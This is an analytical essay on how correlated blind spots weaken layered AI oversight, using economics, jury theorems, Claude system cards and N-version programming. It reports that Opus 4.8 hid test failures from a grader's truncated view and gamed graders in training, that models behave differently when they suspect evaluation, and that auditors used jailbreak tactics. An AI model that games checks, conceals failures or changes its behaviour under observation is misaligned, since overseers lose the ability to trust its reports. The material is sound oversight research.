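# Correlated blind spots when copies of one model fill several evaluation levels

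## Why evaluation in several levels needs independent mistakes

In layered evaluation, one evaluator judges a piece of work and another checks that judgment. There may be further levels of checking, usually with a person at the top, and either a person or an AI model can fill each level. Hospitals, banks and ministries have long worked this way. AI developers have adopted it because people cannot keep pace with AI systems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an AI agent can act faster than a person can review its work, and can work outside the reviewer's expertise. Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines as the design of protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

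*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes a healthcare system in which AI agents, arranged in tiers, monitor, review and criticise the reasoning of agents at their own tier or below. The system calls in a clinician only when a case meets preset conditions. The agents often report confidence above 0.90 in the cases they send to a clinician. In those high-confidence cases, the system's own rating of the risk as high or critical triggers most of the requests. So if every tier underrates the danger of a case in the same way, the clinician may never see it.

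The levels in such a design do not have to be different models. A developer can fill every AI level with copies of one model, which share the same weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine the model's behaviour) but may have different prompts or a different random sampling of words. This is cheap and convenient, but whether it also adds protection depends on how the mistakes at one level relate to the mistakes at the next.

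### Recursive reward modeling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) contains an early and detailed proposal for placing AI helpers between an AI system and its human evaluator. The proposal starts from a simpler method called reward modeling. A user gives feedback on what an AI agent did, a separate network called the reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent learns by trial and error to earn a high score from the reward model. The user only has to tell good outcomes from bad ones, which Leike and colleagues assume is easier for many tasks than producing a good outcome.

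For some tasks people cannot do even that. Leike and colleagues mention machine code, a large corporate network, and a new gene whose effects on an existing ecosystem come late. They propose using the same method to train agents that help with evaluation. The user first trains an agent on a task simple enough to judge unaided. That agent then helps the user evaluate a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. An agent can help by summarising large amounts of material, interpreting the new agent's internals, or solving a smaller problem that the user has split off. If the new agent writes fantasy novels, for example, reading every draft would take the user far too long. Assistant agents therefore summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the user judges the novel using their reports. Each assistant is also trained through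 reward modeling.

As the chain grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluating and relies more on the agents below. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company where managers evaluate their staff with help from other teams, and so on up to the chief executive.

In their proposal, Leike and colleagues allow that all the agents may share parameters, or even be copies of the same agent in different roles. They also leave open whether errors accumulate, so that small mistakes by one agent cause larger ones in the agent it helps to train. They suggest that if a training process could limit this accumulation, one could justify the whole chain step by step, as in a mathematical proof by induction. They mention ensembles (several agents on one task) and agents that actively look for mistakes as possible ways to reduce errors.

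Leike and colleagues warn that if the user forgets to assess some aspect of the outcome, the new agent may take that aspect in an arbitrary direction. They propose that one agent suggest how to split the evaluation into parts and another criticise the split for what it leaves out. This is sensible when the two agents are different, but a copy of the first agent is likely to miss the same aspect that the first one forgot.

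After eight years, it is still unclear how well the method works for AI agents in practical use. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* compares it with debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim before a human judge, and with reward models that score each intermediate step of a solution. The paper concludes that it is too early to rank the three.

### The human hierarchy as a contrast

Unlike copies of one model, the accountant, engineer and lawyer in the company analogy went to different schools, had different careers and read different files. An accountant who cannot tell whether a bridge will stand may still notice that the contractor's price is impossible.

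*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985), published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986, models an organisation that must accept or reject projects, some good and some bad. All evaluators make errors because their information is incomplete. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau evaluates every project and forwards the ones it approves to a higher bureau, and the organisation undertakes only those that both approve. If each bureau approves a certain kind of project with probability p, the pair approves it with probability p². In what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, two firms operate in a market and a project that one rejects can still go to the other, so the probability of approval is p(2 − p).

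Suppose a single evaluator approves 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. The hierarchy then approves 81% of the good projects and 4% of the bad, while the polyarchy approves 99% of the good and 36% of the bad. With a second level in series, the organisation therefore accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. The same arithmetic applies to AI evaluation, where a bad project corresponds to a flawed answer and the 20% is the evaluator's miss rate, the share of flawed answers it passes as sound.

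*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the model to n levels, all of which must approve. A flaw then survives with probability pⁿ. If p is 20%, the probability is 4% with two levels, 0.8% with three and 0.16% with four. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) shows that, cost aside, enough evaluators in a suitable arrangement of hierarchies and polyarchies can reach perfect decisions, as long as their judgments are better than chance.

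This strong result assumes that the evaluators' judgments are independent of each other, an assumption that *The Architecture of Economic Systems* states in a footnote. Multiplying p by p is valid only under that assumption.

The assumption that levels make independent mistakes is somewhat plausible for a human organisation. Sah and Stiglitz observe that organisations often evaluate projects first on technical grounds, then on financial and economic ones, and finally on strategic and political ones, so each level applies different criteria. Independence is still only an approximation, because people learn from the same textbooks and copy the same habits. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which programmers who worked separately made correlated mistakes. According to the same paper, whether a particular human reviewer errs independently of a particular machine should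 be measured rather than presumed.

The assumption of independent mistakes is less plausible for AI evaluators. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument by Google DeepMind that its models could not do severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing their own aims. The argument relied on oversight of AI systems being at least as strong as oversight of human employees. One reason the review gives to doubt this is that many instances with the same weights could fail in the same way at the same time. The review also notes a circularity, because AI systems may help write the monitors and evaluators that later oversee AI systems.

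When evaluators can choose how strict to be, Sah and Stiglitz find that, under their assumptions, a bureau in a hierarchy should set a lower bar than a firm in a polyarchy, partly because someone else will check whatever the bureau approves. This is sound advice if the second check catches mistakes that the first misses. But if the second level is a copy of the first, an organisation that relaxes the first level because the second exists becomes less safe than it was with one strict evaluator.

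### Random errors and blind spots

An evaluator can miss a flaw because of a random error or a blind spot. Suppose an AI model reviews prescriptions, and one has a decimal point in the wrong place. The model samples its output partly at random, so it may overlook the flaw in one run and catch it in the next. This is a random error, and a second sample has a good chance of correcting it. Now suppose the model's training data contained an outdated safe limit for a certain drug. Every run of every copy will pass a dose that exceeds the current limit. This is a blind spot, an error that an evaluator misses systematically, so asking it again or adding more copies does not help.

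*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) makes the point more formally. It describes an evaluator by its partition, roughly the set of distinctions it can draw between inputs. Two inputs in the same cell of the partition look alike to the evaluator, however careful it is. A copy with the same weights, looking at the same material, starts with much the same partition. If a sharper evaluator is added above, the lower one can recognise that its supervisor draws finer distinctions only if the supervisor's replies differ on inputs that look alike to the lower one. Even then, it cannot tell whether those replies are right. Each level therefore needs an evaluator whose own adequacy nobody has certified. The argument is theoretical and does not estimate how often such failures occur, but it explains why people cannot expect a stack of AI levels to discover its blind spots on its own.

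*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) makes a related argument about AI supervisors placed between human operators and AI workers. Such supervisors share internal representations with the agents below them and can inherit those agents' biases. When several supervisors agree, it may be because of their common origin.

Most evaluators miss flaws through both random lapses and blind spots, and a miss rate alone does not separate the two. Two evaluators may each miss 20% of flaws on a single pass, one through random lapses and the other entirely through blind spots. A copy of the first would probably catch some of the flaws it missed, while a copy of the second would miss the same ones.

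### The probability that two levels both miss a flaw

A short calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose each level misses a fraction m of flawed items. Let X be 1 when the first level misses a flawed item and 0 when it catches it, and define Y the same way for the second level. Across flawed items, X and Y both average m, and the probability that both levels miss is the average of XY.

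The error correlation φ (the phi coefficient) is the ordinary correlation between X and Y. It equals their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is the probability that both miss, minus m². A variable that equals 1 with probability m has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)), and both levels have the same one, so the product is m(1 − m). This gives

φ = (P(both miss) − m²) / (m(1 − m)),

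and after rearranging

**P(both miss) = m² + φm(1 − m).**

Sah and Stiglitz use the m² term and set the other term to zero. If the levels have different miss rates m₁ and m₂, the formula becomes m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)), and the reasoning is the same.

Let m be 20%, so that out of 1,000 flawed items 200 get past the first level.

| Relation between the levels | φ | Share of those 200 that the second level also misses | Flaws that pass both levels |
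|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 20% | 4% |
| Partly coinciding errors | 0.39 | about 51% | about 10.2% |
| Perfect copies | 1 | 100% | 20% |

When mistakes are correlated, a second evaluator that catches 80% of all flaws catches a smaller share of those that reach it, because they are the ones the first evaluator missed (third column). At φ = 0.39 it catches slightly under half. A perfect copy, which gives the same verdict on every item, catches none. It also rejects no additional sound items. If one level wrongly rejects 10% of sound items, two independent levels reject 19%, while two perfect copies still reject 10%. The second copy therefore adds only its cost and any false confidence it inspires. Real copies usually fall somewhat short of φ = 1 because random sampling and different prompts make their verdicts vary.

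Correlation matters more, in relative terms, as evaluators improve. With m = 1%, two independent levels let through 0.01% of flaws, while two levels with φ = 0.39 let through about 0.4%, forty times as many. For small m the formula comes close to φm, so a second level multiplies the remaining risk by roughly φ, whereas an independent second level would multiply it by m. Reaching very low failure rates by stacking good evaluators therefore depends almost entirely on φ being low.

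High agreement between two evaluators is poor evidence about φ, because accurate evaluators agree often even when their mistakes are independent. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out that two independent models with 90% accuracy will both be right on 81% of items by chance alone. Learning about blind spots requires looking at the items that at least one evaluator got wrong.

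Two levels can also do better than independence. The coefficient φ is negative when each level is more likely to catch a flaw if the other misses it. With m = 20%, φ can be as low as −0.25, and at that value no flaw passes both levels. An organisation that sends a project to engineers, then to accountants, then to strategists is aiming for this kind of result.

The two-level formula doesn't determine how much further levels would help, because that depends on why the errors coincide. Suppose that 8.9% of flaws are blind spots common to all the evaluators, and that each evaluator independently misses any of the remaining flaws with a probability of 12.2%. These figures reproduce m = 20% and φ = 0.39. Two levels then miss 10.2% of flaws, three miss 9.0%, and adding more can never lower the rate below 8.9%. Three independent evaluators would miss only 0.8%. If flaws instead range smoothly from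 easy to hard (a beta distribution with the same m and φ), three levels miss about 6.6%, and each further level still helps a little. So φ measured on pairs is a useful first number, but it doesn't show whether the miss rate has a floor. A more direct sign of a floor is the co-failure rate, the share of items on which every model in a set is wrong.

### Condorcet's jury theorem and its condition

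Many AI evaluations decide by majority vote among several judges, none of whom has a veto. The classic argument for this comes from the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a choice between two options, one of them correct. If every voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and the voters' correctness is independent, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (counting odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. Each vote is like a toss of the same coin, weighted towards the truth, so over enough tosses the correct side will almost certainly come up more often. Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time, and nine such judges about 98%.

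If one judge is right 80% of the time, the majority vote of nine identical copies is also right 80% of the time, and so is the vote of nine hundred, because the copies all make the same mistakes. In Condorcet's jury theorem, extra voters help only because their mistakes are independent. Researchers express this with the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as a given panel.

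Judges who never communicate are not necessarily independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that two votes can be causally separate, as in a secret ballot, and still coincide because something in the background influenced both. Its examples for human voters are common evidence, a common language or method, and common surroundings such as noise or heat. For AI judges, the corresponding causes would be the same training data, weights, or prompt, or the same misleading document in the context. Running each judge in a separate session stops the judges from influencing one another but leaves all of these causes in place.

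A natural repair is to require independence only after accounting for common causes, but the more of the voters' circumstances are held fixed, the harder it is to claim that voters are competent in all of them. Given a particular body of evidence, for example, the remaining differences between voters may well be random, but some evidence is misleading. A typical voter is right more often than not in ordinary cases, but may be right only 40% of the time when a convincing liar testifies. Adding voters then makes the majority less accurate. Three such voters reach a correct majority 35% of the time, and nine reach it 27% of the time. In a large panel, about six voters in ten will back the wrong answer, so the majority will be wrong more reliably than a single judge. The effect is starker when the voters are copies of one model with a shared blind spot, because nearly all of them miss the flaw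 and their near-unanimity looks like strong support.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe the independence premise as "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. The same holds in the blind-spot example, where every evaluator misses the same 8.9% of flaws and catches most of the rest. As evaluators are added, the share of flaws caught by majority vote approaches 91.1%. A single evaluator catches 80%, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the first few votes.

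Approval in series and majority voting can both be treated as cases of a rule that Sah and Stiglitz study, in which a committee of n members accepts a project once k of them approve. When k equals n, the rule accepts the same projects as an n-level hierarchy, and when k is just over half of n, it is Condorcet's majority rule. Raising k lets fewer flawed items pass but rejects more sound ones, and no choice of k makes copies of one model independent judges.

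### What remains to measure

How much protection an added AI level gives depends partly on how often AI evaluators make the same mistakes, which researchers have to measure. Even unrelated evaluators will share some mistakes because certain items are hard for everyone, so a study has to compare the observed overlap with the overlap expected from the evaluators' accuracy and the items' difficulty alone.

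The overlap may grow as models improve. Better models have lower miss rates, which helps every level, but a rise in φ can cancel the gain. If m halves from 10% to 5% while φ climbs from 0.2 to 0.6, the share of flaws that two levels both miss rises from 2.8% to 3.1%. This trend matters all the more because, as Goel and colleagues note, people find it harder to spot the mistakes of more capable models and may defer more to AI evaluators.

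If the levels do make the same mistakes, a developer might try to restore independence by varying the prompt, hiding the earlier discussion from the reviewer, retraining the model from another random starting point, or bringing in a model from another company. These options differ greatly in cost, and it is unclear which blind spots each one removes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), which concerns AI review of AI-written code, argues that a reviewer needs both a different model and an outside reference, such as a written specification. Without that reference, a reviewer from another company still compares code with code and cannot notice a requirement that nobody wrote down.

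## Claude models auditing a Claude model

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a report called a system card with each major release. Recent cards contain an alignment assessment, which covers whether the new model deceives its users, helps people do harm, acts recklessly or pursues aims of its own. Other Claude models do a large share of this testing, so the cards document layered evaluation within one model family.

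### The levels in the Opus 4.8 assessment

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May 2026, describes the levels in some detail. The target, or model under test, is Opus 4.8. Its predecessor is Claude Opus 4.7, and Claude Mythos Preview is a stronger Claude model that Anthropic had not made generally available.

The largest test is an automated behavioural audit that starts from about 1,300 short scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. An investigator model turns each description into a simulated situation and probes the target in it. It writes the target's standing instructions, plays the user, invents tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. In some sessions the target works on a real but isolated computer, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's own code. A judge then reads what the target did and scores it on several dozen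 dimensions, such as deceiving the user or cooperating with fraud.

Anthropic used two investigators, Mythos Preview and a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 4.7. The variant lacks the usual safeguards, and Anthropic expected it to be especially good at drawing out misuse. Each investigator worked through the whole list, for a total of about 2,600 sessions. The judge's identity is less clear. The main text mentions a "separate judge model" without naming it, but according to the figure captions, both investigator models scored the investigations. The same two models probably did both jobs, though perhaps not in the same session.

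Alongside the audit, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the target's training and had tools based on Opus 4.7 summarise them and rate each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. It also monitors most of its employees' use of the model. Mythos Preview read a near-final draft of the alignment assessment and compared it with the staff's internal discussions.

| Step | Who fills it |
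|---|---|
| Writing the audit scenarios | People, for most of the 1,300 |
| Target | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Investigator | Claude Mythos Preview; helpful-only Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Judge of the audit sessions | Not named in the main text; both investigators, according to the captions |
| Summariser of training transcripts | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Monitor of internal use | Not named; Anthropic refers to an earlier risk report |
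| Readers of summaries and transcripts | Anthropic researchers, on a sample |
| Reviewer of the draft assessment | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Final decision on what the results mean for risk | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a person |

People take part at the start, middle and end of this chain. Anthropic reports that the targeted evaluations generated tens or hundreds of thousands of transcripts, that experts inspected hundreds or thousands of them by hand, and that the whole assessment took over a hundred hours of expert time. A hundred hours spread over a thousand transcripts is six minutes each, and a single audit session can contain dozens of conversations. So people can read closely only a small part of the evidence, and Claude models influence which part. In the training review, for example, a researcher learns of an odd episode if the Opus 4.7 summary mentions what was odd,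 or if the researcher happens to open that transcript.

### What agreement within one family can show

Anthropic notes that the two investigators generally agree. Switching investigators would never have turned a significant result in favour of one model into a significant result against it. This is some evidence that the ranking of models does not depend on the quirks of a single investigator. It is a weak test, however, because a significant advantage could disappear under the other investigator without counting as a reversal.

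The bigger problem is that both investigators come from the same developer, so they may agree because they share assumptions. Opus 4.7 summarises its successor's training transcripts, and a variant of Opus 4.7 investigates that successor. Anthropic trains Claude models towards the values and character described in one document, Claude's constitution. If that training leaves the models prone to overlook some kind of misbehaviour, the target may engage in it and the evaluators may miss it.

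Two examples from the audit's dimensions show how this could happen. Anthropic scores warmth towards the user as a good trait and sycophancy, which includes excessive praise, as a bad one. A judge that shares the target's sense of where warmth becomes flattery would score the target's flattery as warmth. The audit also scores self-serving bias, which includes subtle favouritism towards the model's own developer, and the judges appear to be models from that same developer. Both examples are hypothetical, and nothing in the card indicates that either error occurred, but a second Claude judge would be a poor way to detect such errors.

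Agreement between judges is especially weak evidence when misconduct is rare. Suppose two judges read the same 1,300 transcripts, 13 of which contain something serious, and neither raises false alarms. If each independently misses half of the 13, they disagree on six or seven transcripts and agree on the other 99.5%. If both miss all 13, they agree on 100%. Estimating the error correlation φ requires both judges' verdicts on the same transcripts and a trusted answer for each. The figures in the card are average scores over sessions that each investigator conducted separately, so they cannot be used to calculate φ.

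The card compares the new model's scores with those of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and two investigators pursued the scenarios for every target. If they were the same two throughout, a copy of Mythos Preview investigated Mythos Preview, and a variant of Opus 4.7 investigated Opus 4.7. The baseline for the new model would then rest partly on models investigating themselves or their variants.

Anthropic recognises part of this problem. It used Opus 4.7 as the judge in a separate evaluation of how well the target follows the constitution, and it acknowledges that the judgments may carry that model's biases. To check for favouritism, Anthropic tested whether the judge gives higher scores to work labelled as Claude's. This test is sensible because judges tend to score similar models higher, but a judge that ignores the label can still overlook errors that it would make itself.

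Evaluators can share a blind spot because they see the same limited input, even if they don't share weights. In one case from internal use, a language model grader was meant to stop Opus 4.8 from ending its work too early, but it saw only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript. When it kept reporting that tests were failing, Opus 4.8 opened the script behind the grader, decided that the rejection was wrong, and stopped writing the word "failed". It then produced a large volume of clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view. Another copy of the grader, or a model from any other company, would also have been fooled if it had the same view. Anthropic's separate offline monitoring system caught the case.

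### Checks that do not depend on a Claude judge

The assessment contains several kinds of evidence that weaken the objection. One is a review of the draft by Mythos Preview, which belongs to the same model family as the target. Mythos Preview called the assessment broadly accurate but asked for changes. It pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming, in which a model behaves well in training for the sake of its score, and Anthropic agreed that better measurements would have been desirable. Mythos Preview also recommended that staff confirm a claim about late-training transcripts. So a related model can find real gaps, at least in a written argument.

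In that review, Mythos Preview compared the draft with what Anthropic's staff had discussed, so it could catch the omission of something people already knew. A problem that no lower level had noticed would be missing from both the draft and the discussions. Anthropic also found that, without an instruction to avoid earlier reviews, Claude looked up its own review of the Opus 4.7 card and produced a very similar one. Withholding the earlier reviews removed one source of correlation but left the weights the same.

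In the training review, about 0.1% of episodes contained visible reasoning in which Opus 4.8 tried to work out what a grader would reward, even where that differed from what the task asked for. Anthropic then used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words. It found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of the episodes it sampled, and signs of exploiting that awareness in about 0.5%. The 0.5% is the better figure to compare with the 0.1%, but the comparison is rough because the 0.5% depends on the prompt used and includes cases that Anthropic considers harmless. Even so, the difference suggests that inspecting internal activity can reveal something that a person or a model from any family would miss by reading transcripts.

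Methods that use the target's internals also have weaknesses. When Anthropic suppressed the patterns it associates with the target's awareness of being tested, deception and cooperation with misuse increased moderately. As a control, it suppressed patterns that should have had no meaning, and suppressing one of these reduced the target's stated suspicion of a test about as much as suppressing the real patterns did. It is therefore uncertain how much of the effect came from removing awareness and how much from disturbing the model.

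Elsewhere in the card, the evaluators are less alike. For tests of browser use, professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) helped to develop attacks that hide instructions in web pages, and a program in the test environment, not a Claude model, checked whether each attack had succeeded. For tests of computer use, Anthropic used an attacking tool from the security company Gray Swan. With safeguards on and the target's extended reasoning enabled, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 57.1% of scenarios against Opus 4.8, compared with 14.29% for Opus 4.7. The figures are imprecise because there were only 14 scenarios, but they suggest that resistance to these attacks declined between versions. The behavioural audit, which measures other things, showed broad improvement. This difference is a reason to use more than one kind of evaluator before claiming that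 the new model is better, though it doesn't show that a Claude judge would have missed the decline.

Outside testers add another kind of independence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Andon Labs, a company that tests models in a simulated retail business, both examined Opus 4.8. The institute found that the model, when asked, could tell evaluations from real use with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7, which limits what any of the behavioural tests can prove. Anthropic still ran most of the evaluations itself, so outside testers reduce the reliance on Claude judges but don't remove it.

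### The 2025 exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own alignment evaluations on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's evaluations, which covered four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and, for comparison, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

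This exchange changed only some of the evaluation levels, although it is sometimes used as a model of independence. In Anthropic's half, a helpful-only Claude Opus 4 was the auditor, the same job as the investigator in the later card, and Claude Opus 4 was also the judge. Researchers read Claude-written summaries and examined transcripts by hand. The target therefore came from a different model family than its evaluators, but the evaluators were still closely related to each other.

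The results are evidence against simple favouritism. The judge did not see which model it was scoring, except in rare cases where a model named itself. Overall, Bowman and colleagues found that o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as or better than Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with harmful requests. All the models except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy. A Claude judge can evidently score a competitor's model above a Claude model. A blind spot in the judge would be harder to detect from these scores than favouritism, because it would hide the same kind of error in every model's transcripts.

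In a second audit, also run by Claude models, o3 no longer came out better than the Claude 4 models. An auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4 investigated each model 50 times without a list of scenarios, making many short attempts to draw out harmful answers, and Sonnet 4 scored the harm. The two procedures differed in the auditor, the judge and the style of questioning, so it isn't possible to say which difference mattered. But the result shows that the choice of auditor is part of the measurement, since two evaluators from one family can disagree about something important.

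The exercise also exposed problems with using one company's tools on another company's models. Anthropic had built its text-only setup for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts. The auditor often failed to carry out complex scenarios as planned, and the judge often lost track of the consequences of a model's actions. Bowman and colleagues therefore did not score strategic deception and self-preservation, which are among the behaviours that matter most. An evaluator unfamiliar with a model may have different blind spots from the developer's, but it may also make more mistakes.

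OpenAI's half of the exercise, which ran OpenAI's tests on Claude models, is the part that bears directly on Claude's blind spots. Bowman and colleagues say it gave them new evidence about their models' alignment, robustness and instruction-following. They still expect such exchanges to remain a small part of their work because they take a lot of coordination, and they think openly releasing evaluation materials is easier to scale. Open release would let many more people run tests, but if they all used the same scenarios and the same auditor, some of the independence of having many testers would be lost.

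### What many copies of one auditor can recover

The second auditor came from an earlier Anthropic project, *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). In one experiment, researchers gave the agent a model with a planted flaw, which let them count how often the agent found it. A single agent found the flaw 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents working in parallel raised the success rate to 42%.

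In the 2025 exchange, Bowman and colleagues observed that an auditor tends to try several related strategies within one investigation. One auditor tried to get lock-picking instructions through reverse psychology, insisting that it did *not* want to know. When that failed, it claimed to be designing a video game. Another run of the same auditor might start from a different idea, which suggests why copies help. Running many copies covers more of the approaches the model can think of, and pooling their results lets a lucky find in one run count for all of them.

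If the agents succeed independently and the pooling step always recognises a correct finding, a group of n agents succeeds whenever at least one of them does, which has probability 1 − 0.87ⁿ. Four agents would reach 42.7%, about the same as the reported 42%, and ten would reach 75%. A larger group that reaches only 42% falls short of this calculation, either because the agents repeated each other's unsuccessful ideas or because the pooling step failed to pick the right answer from among wrong ones. The two success rates alone aren't enough to determine which.

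The large improvement from 13% to 42% is a good reason to run an auditor more than once. But when a lone agent finds a flaw 13% of the time, its misses come from random variation, not a blind spot. If one agent's chance of finding a flaw is zero, the formula gives zero for ten agents and for a thousand. The experiment therefore measures how much extra copies help with flaws that their model can sometimes detect, and it provides no information about flaws that all of them miss.

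In a real audit, nobody has planted the flaw. If a hundred copies search and find nothing, the target may be sound, or it may have a flaw that the copies cannot recognise, and their reports would look the same either way. One way to tell these cases apart is to plant a wide variety of flaws and look for those that no copy finds. Another is to have people, or models with a different origin, search the same target.

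### Newer cards and other developers

In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents involving the behaviour of models in cybersecurity evaluations. On this account, actual incidents led to the change, and no improvement in the investigator or the judge was needed to reveal them.

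Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the newest release, from November, is one underlying model with two names and different safeguards for each. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the model's card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The main parts of the card are again an automated behavioural audit, a test for self-serving bias, testing by the UK AI Security Institute and an analysis of the model's internals. Working from largely the same evidence as Anthropic, he tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment is low, but disputes the company's decision that the model does not cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

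Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the outside testers also included Frontier Design and METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. The article adds that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. If the target behaves better because it suspects a test, the investigator, the judge, the human reader and the outside tester will all see the same misleading transcript. A judge from another company would not help. In response, Anthropic also uses other kinds of evidence, including records of internal use and research on the model's internals.

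The same chain is harder to trace for other developers. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, he contrasts Anthropic's 150 pages with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro, which withholds a number of results, and complains that Anthropic's card withholds some too. These comparisons concern how much the companies publish and don't establish whether OpenAI or Google name the models that investigate and judge. A developer could provide that information in a few lines. Without it, an outsider who reads that two AI evaluators approved a model cannot tell whether the evaluators were different models or the same model used twice.

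## Programs written independently, first by people and then by coding models

Anthropic's system cards lack the data needed to calculate the error correlation φ, but software engineers have collected this kind of data since the 1980s. They had many people write the same program, ran all the versions on the same inputs, and counted the inputs on which several versions failed. A version that fails on an input corresponds to an evaluator that misses a flaw.

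### N-version programming

In N-version programming, separate teams write N versions of a program from one specification of what it must do. The versions run in parallel on the same input, and a voter compares their outputs and uses the majority's. With three versions, a mistake in one does no harm as long as the other two are right. Chen and Avizienis proposed the method in 1978 by analogy with hardware, where engineers had long used redundant components. Hardware fails largely because parts wear out, and three parts rarely wear out at the same moment. Software fails because of design mistakes, and three teams can make the same one.

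Engineers used two-version designs for some critical systems. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs, and the lights turned red when their outputs differed.

Some advocates expected further savings. They argued that a team could test two versions against each other by running both on many inputs and assuming that any output they agreed on was correct. Each version could then be less reliable than a single program would have to be. One suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. These arguments all assume that independently written programs rarely fail together.

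### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students in graduate and senior-level computing classes wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Their paid computing experience ranged from none to more than ten years, but most had only a few months.

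The program was for a hypothetical anti-missile system. It had to read up to 100 radar points, check 15 conditions on them (for example, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out mistakes that several programs shared. All 27 then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 true-or-false results differed from a reference program's.

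Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate pᵢ to test whether the programs failed independently. If they did, the probability that no program fails on an input is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). They calculated the probability that exactly one program fails in a similar way, then subtracted both from 1 to get the probability that two or more fail together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post about software engineering data, calculates that independence predicts about 127 such inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and they needed only 2.33 to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

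All the shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson identified involved programs from both Virginia and Irvine, so training at the same university does not explain the overlap. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program failed on all of those and 613 others. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. The correlation φ between their errors is about 0.59, although the programmers worked on opposite sides of the country and did not confer.

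Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half were shared by two or more programs. Some of the unshared faults were slips, such as one programmer's typing y[i] instead of y[j], which caused 1,297 failures. The shared faults came more from misunderstanding. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees.

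Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and testing may catch random slips but leave the errors that come from difficult parts of the problem. If so, the mistakes left in finished programs are more alike than the mistakes people make while writing them. The same may be true of layered evaluation, where early levels remove the easy flaws and the top level receives those that most evaluators find hard to detect.

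### The dispute

Avizienis and several of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) objected that the experiment had used a casual classroom process. They argued that careful specification, testing and communication rules would have removed most of the faults, and that their own experiments had found few identical ones. In one of those experiments, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

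Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the objection confuses faults with failures. Two programs with different faults can fail on the same input, and a vote compares only the outputs. The UCLA group had not published a test of whether failures were independent. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ, while the 1986 specification gave no such instructions.

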